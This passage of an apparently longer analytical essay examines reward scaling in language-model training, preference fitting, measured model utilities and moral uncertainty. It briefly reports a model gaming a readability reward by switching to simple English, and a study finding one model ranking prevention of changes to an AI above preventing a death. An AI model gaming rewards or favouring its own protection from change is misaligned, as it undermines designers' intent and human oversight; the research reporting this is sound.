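The sums have an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.50, so standardising them keeps the second answer far above the third. If we instead standardise each reward before adding them, correctness becomes 1, 1, −1, −1 and brevity becomes 1, −1, 1, −1. The second and third answers then tie at 0, so the system learns nothing from one being right and the other wrong. They tie because correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and brevity has one of 0.05, so dividing each by its own standard deviation makes a point of brevity count ten times as much as a point of correctness. Giving correctness ten times the weight of brevity after standardising would undo this.

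The exchange rate also depends on the other answers in the group. If the first answer had been correct but long, only the third would be short, and the brevity scores would be −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58. The two correct answers would then total 0.42 each. The third answer, which is wrong, would total 0.73, the highest advantage in the group, although neither it nor the second answer has changed. The method violates a condition like Arrow's third, that the ranking of two options should not depend on the others. Variance voting, a proposal for acting under moral uncertainty, uses the same arithmetic.

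*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images, points out a benefit of standardising each reward separately. Two answers with the same weighted sum of rewards can then get different advantages, so training retains more information about how they differ. This is useful if the weighted sum was only a rough guess at what the designer wanted. If the sum did express what the designer wanted, the two answers were equally good, and there is no reason to favour either.

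Other ways of comparing spreads need more than an interval scale. *SAW* (2026) divides the standard deviation by the average. For rewards of 0 and 1 this ratio is 1, but adding 1 to both rewards reduces it to a third, so the ratio makes sense only if the reward has a meaningful zero. *PerturbCellRL* (2026), which works on simulated cells, standardises one reward and leaves two others on their original scales from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable compromise when designers know what some of their units mean.

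### Experiments with separate standardisation

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) standardised each reward within the group and then added the results, as in the last column of the table. They proved that shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive constant cannot change the ranking of the answers. With *K* uncorrelated rewards and a large group, each reward has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage, whatever its original spread.

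They tested the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores had the larger spread, and ordinary GRPO improved readability but lowered accuracy. With Llama, a small open model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Sometimes the model stopped using Japanese and answered in simple English, which scored highly for readability. Standardising each reward separately raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A language model acting as judge preferred these translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

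Further tests suggest that the main problem was a poor choice of scale. When they added a large penalty for answering in the wrong language to a similar Chinese task, GRPO won 71.5% of comparisons and their method won 74.0%. They also measured each reward's average and spread once, on older data, and used those numbers throughout training. This prevented the problem almost as well as standardising within each group, though they warn that it can make training unstable when the type of text changes.

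In a simpler experiment, a program chose among 50 options, and three rewards measured each option's value with very different amounts of noise. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the less noisy rewards. Standardising the rewards helped because the noisiest reward's large spread was mostly random error. But it would have reduced that reward's weight just as much if the spread had reflected large benefits and harms. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a mistake when one objective matters more than another, such as safety over style.

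*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and then standardises the total again across all the prompts in a batch. Liu and colleagues argue for the rule with an example of two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the advantages are the same. Standardising each reward first doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41, which Liu and colleagues think is right because a bigger success should give a stronger signal.

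GRPO would also distinguish these cases if it didn't divide by the standard deviation at all. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small model to use software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct tool calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. These are the averages of five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
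| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The first two methods add the same raw rewards, so they use the same exchange rate between rewards. Removing the division changes only the size of the steps and how much each prompt counts, but without it the model failed to learn the format at all. *Learn What's Left* shows that GDPO's final standardisation also affects step sizes. With a single reward, this standardisation doubles the advantages if only a quarter of the prompts produce answers that differ in reward.

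Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. They ran five tests on each model. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four, and it produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. Standardising the length reward may explain why there were fewer overlong answers. If 15 of 16 answers are short enough, the length reward has a standard deviation of about 0.24, and standardising widens the gap between short and long answers from 1 to about 4.1. If half the answers are correct, the gap between right and wrong answers widens only to 2. A rare overlong answer is therefore penalised about twice as much as a wrong one, though both rewards started with the same range.

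When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, and it clearly rose only at 0.25. Changing the reward itself worked better than changing the weights. They gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a long correct answer scored higher than any wrong one on correctness and no lower on length. It therefore ranked higher whatever the weights. On AIME, a difficult competition, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

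Other researchers have had mixed results. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on people's preferences and on faithfulness to the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other, while training on both raised both scores. *Two is better than one* compared two methods whose advantages had the same overall spread, so larger steps don't explain why standardising first worked better. However, in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide based on small training runs, Verma calls GDPO an idea that failed.

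Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, compared GDPO and GRPO on programming problems, using models of four sizes. GDPO was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points better at the largest. Their own method beat GRPO by between 0.8 and 4.2 points. It keeps the designer's weighted sum but divides it by a number that depends only on how the rewards correlate. In the four-answer example, the advantages would be 0.39, 0.32, −0.32 and −0.39, so the correct but long answer still gets a much higher advantage than the wrong but short one. But doubling every reward doubles every advantage, so the units again affect the size of the steps.

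Standardising rewards doesn't guarantee them equal influence when they overlap. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* notes that positively correlated rewards still strengthen each other's connection with the total. The same can happen in any weighted sum. In Hu and colleagues' programming task, a program earns 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running and 0.60 for passing every test. Each stage requires the one before it, so a program that passes every test earns all four rewards. It therefore scores 0.95 more than a program with a syntax error, and 0.60 more than one that runs but fails a test.

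### Training on order alone

Some researchers train on ranks so that they don't have to choose reward sizes. Zap and colleagues replaced each reward with its position in a list from worst to best. Their agent recorded how often each action led to each position, and scored the action by its chance of leading to a better position than another available action does, counting a tie as half a win. On a pole-balancing task, this method learned faster than the standard one. On Acrobot, it learned more slowly at first but caught up later.

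Without sizes, the agent can't tell a small loss from a disaster. Suppose treatment X leaves a patient unchanged, while Y cures 60% of patients and kills the rest. Y leads to a better result than X 60% of the time, so the agent prefers Y. It would still prefer Y if the other 40% got only a headache. If a cure is worth 1, no change is worth 0 and death is worth −10, the expected value of Y is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4. If the bad outcome is a headache worth −0.1, the expected value is 0.56.

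Zap and colleagues were partly motivated by a medical example. They objected that adding up numerical rewards allows enough cures to make up for a death. Their solution makes the agent avoid the lowest position entirely, but an agent that follows this rule will refuse even a one-in-a-million risk of death, however great the benefit. A ranking can't express the view between these extremes, that some risks are worth taking and others are not.

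In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) returned to ranks for language models. They argue that reward models, which engineers fit to comparisons, predict which answer is better more reliably than they predict by how much. GOPO gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others equally between them. In a summarisation task, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached GRPO's final reward after 100 steps. At that point, a language model acting as judge preferred it to the final GRPO model 52% of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

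Part of this gain in speed may come from larger steps. Choi and colleagues show that the squared size of the random part of an update is proportional to the average squared advantage. With groups of eight answers, this average is about 1.71 for GOPO and 1 for GRPO. They also observe that GOPO drifts from the reference model faster. An engineer could also make GRPO's steps larger, without discarding any information.

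Replacing rewards with ranks also doesn't remove sizes from training, because the algorithm still needs a number for each answer. GOPO turns rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 into 2, 0 and −2, and it does the same to 0.90, 0.11 and 0.10. This equal spacing is still an assumption about the size of the gaps, though a reasonable one when the original gaps are unreliable.

### Whether influence on training makes a size of value

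Even if doubling a reward changes how a system turns out, the reward's size may not measure how much something is worth, because we can undo the change by adjusting other settings. Suppose an engineer who uses simple updates on raw rewards makes every reward and β ten times as large, and the learning rate ten times smaller. Training then goes through exactly the same steps and produces the same model. If the size of the reward were a size of value, one of these two identical models would value everything ten times as much as the other. This looks like the absolutist's doubling of every mass, and a comparativist about value would deny that there is any difference.

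The argument applies only to the overall size of a reward. It leaves the ratios of gaps within a reward, the exchange rate between rewards, and the ratio of *r* to β, all of which can affect what the best policy gives up and for what. Whitfill and Slocum want reward differences to measure these tradeoffs, so that a difference of five is worth five differences of one. If valuing something more means being willing to give up more for it, these ratios are sizes of value.

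An opponent can reply that a willingness to make trades may be an accident of the method. In the four-answer example, brevity gained weight when one answer in the group became longer, although nobody had changed their mind about how much brevity matters. The ratios more plausibly measure value when they come from someone's preferences, as in Bowling and colleagues' construction. Even then, they measure the designer's values, which the trained system may not share. Liu and colleagues halved the weight on length, so that the reward treated a short answer as worth half as much correctness as before, but their model kept its answers short almost as often.

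## What choices reveal about the size of a reward

The size of a reward could measure a designer's values if it came from the designer's preferences. In practice, engineers who train language models usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each choice records only an order, but engineers use thousands of them to train a reward model that might score one answer 2.3 and another −0.8. The gap between these numbers depends on an assumption about how often people choose the worse answer.

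### Fitting scores to choices

Engineers have good reasons to ask for comparisons instead of scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven online experiments in which some people gave numerical answers and others only said which of two items had the larger number. People's estimates of the distances between cities put two distances in the wrong order 46% of the time, while people who compared the distances directly were wrong 17% of the time. Comparing was also faster and more consistent in the other six tasks.

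The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*s*)),

where *r* is an answer's score and *s* is the amount of noise in people's choices. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Engineers usually set *s* to 1 and look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people prefer A in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is log(731/269), or about 1, because the formula then gives 73.1%. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so a reward model has to infer such rates from choices between similar answers.

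The formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. We could add 50 to the score of every answer to a physics question, and the model would fit the choices exactly as well. A physics answer that scores 5 is therefore not shown to be better than a poem that scores 3. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this freedom is harmless in training. Two reward functions express the same preferences between language models exactly when

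*r*₁(*x*, *y*) = *a* *r*₂(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*x*),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *a* is positive. Each prompt can have its own constant *b*, because every language model has to answer every prompt and so gains the same amount. But *a* must be the same for all prompts, since otherwise an improvement on one prompt would count for more against an improvement on another.

The choices don't fix the unit either. Doubling both *s* and every score leaves all the probabilities the same. Shah and colleagues assume *s* is known, and setting it to 1 makes the chooser's noise the unit of reward. Suppose a hurried labeller prefers A to B 73.1% of the time and a careful one prefers it 88.1% of the time. Fitting each labeller separately with *s* = 1 gives gaps of 1 and 2, although both may think A is better by the same amount. The difference can matter in training, where a larger gap moves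 the system further from the reference model if β stays the same.

If a labeller always prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model has no best finite estimate of the gap between the two rewards, because a larger gap always makes the recorded choices more probable. The model estimates the size of a gap from inconsistency in people's choices, so a perfectly consistent person's choices give only a ranking.

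### How the shape of the noise affects the sizes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic curve, but we could also use a normal curve, as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone did. On his model, each judgement adds a normally distributed error to the true difference. Suppose labellers notice a dangerous medical error 73.1% of the time, because few of them know the subject, and notice a spelling mistake 98.2% of the time. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the two curves give these gaps:

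| Rate of preference | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 98.2% | 4.00 | 2.10 |
| Ratio of the gaps | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Changing the unit would not have affected the ratio of the gaps, so the two sets of scores are not versions of one interval scale. Someone who has only these two rates can't tell whether the second gap is 4 or 3.4 times the first.

More comparisons could help settle which curve is right. If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, and likewise B to C, C to D and D to E, the logistic curve predicts they will prefer A to E 98.2% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 99.3%. A few thousand comparisons of A with E could distinguish these two predictions. If one curve passed many such tests, we could measure one gap by laying copies of another end to end, as in difference measurement.

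But the scale might still measure only how easily people can tell answers apart. Both curves treat the spelling mistake as more than three times as important as the medical error. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection using two corrections that people prefer almost every time, one to spelling and one to dangerous medical advice. Because the rates are equal, the fitted gaps are too, but the medical correction could save someone's life.

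### Which rewards the data cannot tell apart

A reward is only partially identifiable if several rewards would fit the data equally well, however much data we collected. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible given different kinds of data. They considered systems that receive a reward at each step, such as a robot moving through a building.

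Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than perfect ones. If people always prefer the sequence of steps with the higher total reward, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change their choices. In some environments, neither does any other change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. If people instead make errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, and can compare sequences of any length, their choice rates determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This includes the unit, because Skalse and colleagues assume that we know how much noise there is, and the zero, because people can compare a step with an empty sequence, which earns nothing.

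Comparisons of complete sequences leave more of the reward undetermined. Suppose a robot earns 0 for reaching a corridor and then 10 for reaching the exit, without discounting. Rewards of 6 and 4 would give the same total. In general, we can assign a potential to each place, add it to the reward for arriving there and subtract it from the reward for leaving. These changes cancel over a complete journey, so comparing journeys can't tell us which step was valuable.

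Demonstrations, in which the system watches an expert act, reveal even less about the reward. If an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, the expert's choice depends only on the average of the two rooms' rewards. Rewards of 10 and 0 would produce the same behaviour as 5 and 5, or 100 and −90. In a building where the action always leads to the first room, these rewards would support very different choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another with different probabilities.

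Most of this ambiguity is harmless if we want the best policy in the same environment, because the same behaviour is then best under every reward that fits the data. The exception is data from perfect comparisons, which reveal only an order. An order isn't enough to find the best policy when the results of actions depend on chance. These results assume unlimited data and people who make errors exactly as the model predicts, which real people rarely do.

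### Why order cannot settle every trade-off

Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result for language models. They assume that a developer has preferences between whole models, and that these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer the developer prefers. A model is feasible if training could produce it without drifting too far from the original model. They show that no algorithm that uses only these data can find the developer's most preferred feasible model for all preferences and all sets of feasible models.

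Suppose one prompt asks for the dose of a drug and another asks for a birthday poem, and only two models are feasible. Model A gives the right dose and a dull poem, while model B gives a slightly wrong dose and a good poem. A hospital values the better dose at 10 and the better poem at 1, so it should choose A. A greeting-card company values the dose at 1 and the poem at 10, so it should choose B. But both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the good poem to the dull one, so they label the data identically. Any algorithm given the same data and feasible set will recommend the same model to both, so one of them will get the wrong model.

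The theorem requires an algorithm to succeed for every possible preference, and it matters only when the developer must give up one improvement for another among the feasible models. So it doesn't imply that algorithms usually choose badly.

The theorem also doesn't apply to choice rates, because each label reports the developer's preference without error. In principle, labellers at the hospital and the card company could waver at different rates, and the Bradley–Terry model would then assign different reward gaps. The argument against relying on those rates is Whitfill and Slocum's objection about spelling and medical advice.

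Whitfill and Slocum's data leave the trade-off open because every comparison concerns one prompt at a time. Other choices could settle it. We could ask the hospital to choose between a correct dose with a dull poem and a wrong dose with a good one, and that single ordinal choice would settle which model is better. Choices between lotteries can also reveal the sizes of rewards.

### Asking people what they would pay

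To solve this, they ask labellers for the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They then fit scores so that the difference between the two answers' scores is as close as possible to that amount. They prove that, with enough data, maximising these scores finds the best feasible model if each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who were either undergraduates or freelancers with labelling experience. The labellers chose the better of two answers and said how much the improvement was worth, but they didn't pay for it. In some cases, they compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money. Whitfill and Slocum reported that giving amounts took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures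 was only a spreadsheet error message, and replacing it was worth 6.34. Replacing an informal explanation of the nuclear family with a more formal one was worth 0.13.

They compared two ways of training on these data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the model's own probabilities instead of fitting a separate reward model. The cardinal version (CDPO) adjusts the same probabilities to match the stated amounts.

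In the first experiment, the models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right in 91.7% and DPO in 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs, because the labellers made a separate judgement about the whole model.

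The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people, so the sizes were correct by definition. CDPO earned about 50% more reward than DPO, which shows that sizes are useful when we have the right ones. A third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
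| Agreement on matters of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on matters of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on substance and worse on style, as expected if labellers would pay more for substance. But another language model decided which differences were substantive, and both methods lost to GPT-4 in nearly every comparison. CDPO's advantage also depended on β. When β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO's weighted agreement was 75.6% and DPO's was 47.2%.

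Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the stated amounts refute the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This doesn't follow, because the model assumes logistic errors in repeated judgements of one pair and allows any distribution of gaps across different pairs. A better argument is that CDPO's error in predicting new stated amounts was 56% smaller than DPO's. We would expect CDPO to do better because it had trained on such amounts, but it could not have learned to predict them if they were only noise.

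### Whether a dollar means the same to everyone

A rich labeller may offer $20 for an improvement, while a poor labeller who values it just as much would pay only $2. If we used the raw amounts, the rich labeller's judgements would have ten times as much influence. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation can reverse a trade-off. Suppose the rich labeller offers $20 to fix one answer, the poor labeller offers $3 to fix another, and a model can fix only one of them. The raw amounts favour the first. If the standard deviation is $10 for the rich labeller and $1 for the poor labeller, the adjusted amounts are 2 and 3, which favour the second.

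Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by their result that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change the preference it expresses. But that result allows one constant for the whole reward, not a different constant for each labeller. The division is a normalisation that treats everyone's typical improvement as equally important. This is reasonable if the labellers differ only in wealth and judge similar prompts. If the rich labeller had judged answers about medicine and the poor one had judged poems, dividing would make a typical improvement to a poem count as much as a typical improvement to medical advice. Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data, so we can't tell from the amounts alone whether they differ because of the labellers' wealth or because of the prompts they judged.

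Dividing each person's amounts by a constant also can't correct for a labeller's limited budget. A rich person might offer $1 to correct a spelling mistake and $1,000 to avoid dangerous advice. Someone with $100 to spare might agree about the importance of both and still offer only $1 and $100. The ratio is 1,000 for the first person and 100 for the second, and rescaling changes neither. This may not matter for improvements worth a few dollars, but the method is supposed to be most useful for grave errors.

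One remedy would be to have every labeller divide the same imaginary budget on the developer's behalf. Whitfill and Slocum mention fixed budgets as a direction for future work. This would keep differences in personal wealth from affecting the answers, and it suits their aim of capturing one developer's preferences. The labellers would still have to agree with the developer about what the money should buy.

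### Utilities from a language model's own choices

Other researchers have applied these methods to choices that language models make themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They repeated each question and reversed the order of the options. They then gave each outcome *x* a mean utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

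Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*))/√(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Each outcome has its own noise, so the same gap in mean utility can correspond to different rates of choice.

Larger models were more consistent. The largest ones preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the triples, and the fitted utilities predicted their other choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

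They also calculated exchange rates between goods by fitting each good's utility to the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the quantity, and finding the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. They reported that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

This kind of exchange rate depends less on the fitting method than the utilities do, because it is a claim that the model is indifferent between two outcomes, which is a claim about order. Normal and logistic curves both give a utility gap of zero when a model chooses each option half the time. But the rate is still sensitive to errors. If the two goods have the same *a*, a rate of ten to one means that their curves are 2.3*a* apart. Overestimating that distance by 10% would give a rate of 12.6 to one.

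Models sometimes chose whichever option came first, as GPT-4o did when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret picking the first option as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved their predictions. A bias towards the first option that affects only close choices would also explain the pattern.

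### Rewording and context

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, changed the punctuation and option labels, and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated. Utilities measured at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had correlations above 0.99. But a correlation stays the same when the unit changes. When a model answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the logarithm of the odds, which would double every gap in a Bradley–Terry fit without changing the model.

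Researchers had already raised similar doubts about cultural questionnaires. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models come from the models or from the survey's design. It concluded that current surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either without a context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions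 when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. In a separate test of one model on comparisons between countries, context had a significant effect in 37% of cases, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for temperature.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. They calculated these rates by dividing one mean utility by another, with "no change" set at zero. This method, which differs from Mazeika and colleagues', relies on the sizes of the utilities. If saving a life has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, the ratio is 2, but the model would not necessarily give up $2 million for the life, because $2 million need not have twice the utility of $1 million. The factor also compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, so random error alone would make it greater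 than 1. The changes in rank don't depend on this calculation, though, and they show that a single ranking would misdescribe some of the models' choices about life and death.

Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the context changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user wants it to write. A person might also express different values in a school essay and a Reddit post without changing their mind.

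### Testing whether the sizes are real

A utility function can predict a model's new choices even if the differences between the model's values have no meaningful sizes. For example, a program could store a ranked list of outcomes and always choose the higher one. A fitted utility function could predict every choice it makes, although the program contains no information about the gaps between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple functions to predict utilities from the models' internal activity, but they judged these functions by how well they predicted choices, and an outcome's position in the program's list would also predict the program's choices.

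Agreement between methods that rely on different assumptions would be better evidence. If choice rates put B 80% of the way from C to A, the model should be indifferent between B and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. If a model had only a ranking, there would be no reason to expect this agreement, so this is their best evidence that the sizes of utilities are meaningful.

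The sizes should also be consistent with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with six language models that judged flights, apartments and hotels on behalf of a person with stated preferences. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for each item, and separately how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If the person would pay at most $200 for one hotel and $150 for another, and both have the same listed price, a price change of $50 should make them equally good. Likewise, for any three items A, B and C, the difference between A and C should equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

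Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers so that random variation would not count as inconsistency, and they let each item have any value. They still found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could remove, especially between the two kinds of question. Their test assumes, as Whitfill and Slocum do, that each extra dollar is worth the same. It also measures the models' estimates of someone else's preferences, so it doesn't show directly that a model's own values lack sizes. Researchers could give the same test to Whitfill and Slocum's labellers by asking what they would pay to go from answer A to B, from B to C and from A to C.

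Another test is whether the sizes affect what a model does when it isn't answering questions about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was best. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred the work for high-utility outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, because urging them to make an effort produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful lowered the figure to 40.5%, so the models didn't ignore the consequences entirely.

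Many of the low-utility outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment were still good, such as saving the lives of people from a country the model ranked low. A model that worked equally hard for any decent cause would give the same result, even if it valued some causes much more than others. A closer test of size would give the model a limited number of words and make it choose which of two tasks to spend them on. If one outcome's fitted advantage were three times another's, the model should give up as much as three percentage points in the chance of the smaller benefit for each point it gains in the chance of the larger one.

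## Whether the stakes of rival moral theories can be compared

A person who divides limited time between two causes shows how much each one matters to them. There are no similar trades to show how the stakes of rival moral theories compare. Someone certain that only pleasure is good will give up one pleasure for a greater one, and someone certain that only self-realisation (the development of a person's abilities) is good will give up some of it now to gain more later, but neither would give up either good for the sake of the other. Yet someone unsure which of them is right may have to choose between an act that produces more pleasure and one that produces more self-realisation.

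### The rule and what it needs

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people in this position should maximise expected choice-worthiness if they can compare what is at stake on each theory. If someone has a credence of cr(*Tᵢ*) in theory *Tᵢ*, and CW*ᵢ*(A) is the choice-worthiness of option A on that theory, the expected choice-worthiness of A is

Σ cr(*Tᵢ*) × CW*ᵢ*(A),

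and the person should choose the option for which this sum is highest.

The philosopher James Hudson described a case in 1989 that shows what the rule needs. A woman has a credence of 0.6 that only pleasure is good in itself and 0.4 that only self-realisation is. Act A would produce 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realisation, and act B would produce 9 and 30. If every unit counts as 1, A gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and B gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 30 = 17.4, so she should choose B. If a unit of self-realisation counts *k* times as much as a unit of pleasure, B's lead is

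0.4 × 28*k* − 0.6 × 1 = 11.2*k* − 0.6,

so she should choose B only if *k* is more than about 0.054.

A value for *k* is an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how a difference in choice-worthiness on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. The rule doesn't require her to compare levels, because adding a constant to one theory's numbers wouldn't change B's lead. But she does need the sizes of differences within each theory. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* points out that an average can't include a theory that only ranks the options, and treats this as a harder problem than comparing theories that have interval scales.

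MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. Suppose Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons in the relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which it is before deciding how seriously to take the risk.

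### Three reasons for doubt

MacAskill and colleagues set out three arguments that intertheoretic comparisons are impossible or lead to bad advice, and go on to reject all three.

One argument against comparability uses hard cases, such as utilitarianism and prioritarianism. It isn't clear whether prioritarians give the worse off more weight than utilitarians do, or give the better off less. Suppose a prioritarian scores each person's well-being by its square root. At a well-being of *w*, a small benefit counts for 1/(2√*w*) prioritarian units per unit of well-being, which is 1/8 when *w* is 16 and 1/16 when *w* is 64. If one prioritarian unit equals 8 utilitarian units, the two theories give the same weight to someone at 16, and the prioritarian gives half as much weight as the utilitarian to someone at 64. If one prioritarian unit equals 16 utilitarian units, the weights are the same at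 64, and the prioritarian gives twice as much at 16. Neither theory seems to determine which rate is right.

In other cases there is a natural comparison, but it leaves the less demanding theory with hardly any effect on the result. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of happiness, and average utilitarians want the highest average. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If we call the present average 1, the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion while the average falls to 0.5. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the total utilitarian's gain is 12 billion times the average utilitarian's loss. The rule therefore recommends the policy to anyone less than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism, which Hedden thinks is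 crazy.

Changing the unit only changes which cases cause the problem. Suppose we multiply the average by 6 billion, so that a benefit to someone in a population of the present size counts the same on both theories. The average utilitarian's loss is now 3 billion and the total utilitarian's gain is still 6 billion, so the rule recommends the policy to anyone with a credence of more than a third in total utilitarianism. But if average happiness halved while the population rose to 6 trillion, the gain would be about 1,000 times the loss, and if the population rose to only 12.006 billion, the loss would be 1,000 times the gain. Hedden concludes that, whatever unit we choose, total utilitarianism will swamp average utilitarianism for large increases in population, and the reverse will happen for small ones.

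The most general argument is that a theory's unit of choice-worthiness is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues attribute it to Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, who rejects the rule because he thinks it falsely assumes that these comparisons are meaningful. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the two gaps are equal on a theory when B is exactly as choice-worthy as an even chance of A or C.
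2. A ranking of such prospects that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms fixes choice-worthiness only up to a positive affine transformation, so its unit is arbitrary.
3. There is nothing more to choice-worthiness on a theory than the theory's ranking of prospects.
4. Therefore it is meaningless to say that a unit on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another.

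The argument depends on the third premise, because the other two show only that a ranking doesn't contain a unit, and something else in the theory might. The premise is appealing because someone who was certain of a theory would make the same choices whatever unit we used to describe it. Edward Gracely had taken a similar position in 1996, denying that there is any scale of wrongness outside particular theories on which we could compare their judgements. He advised people to work out which theory is most likely to be right and follow it.

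### Comparisons that seem easy

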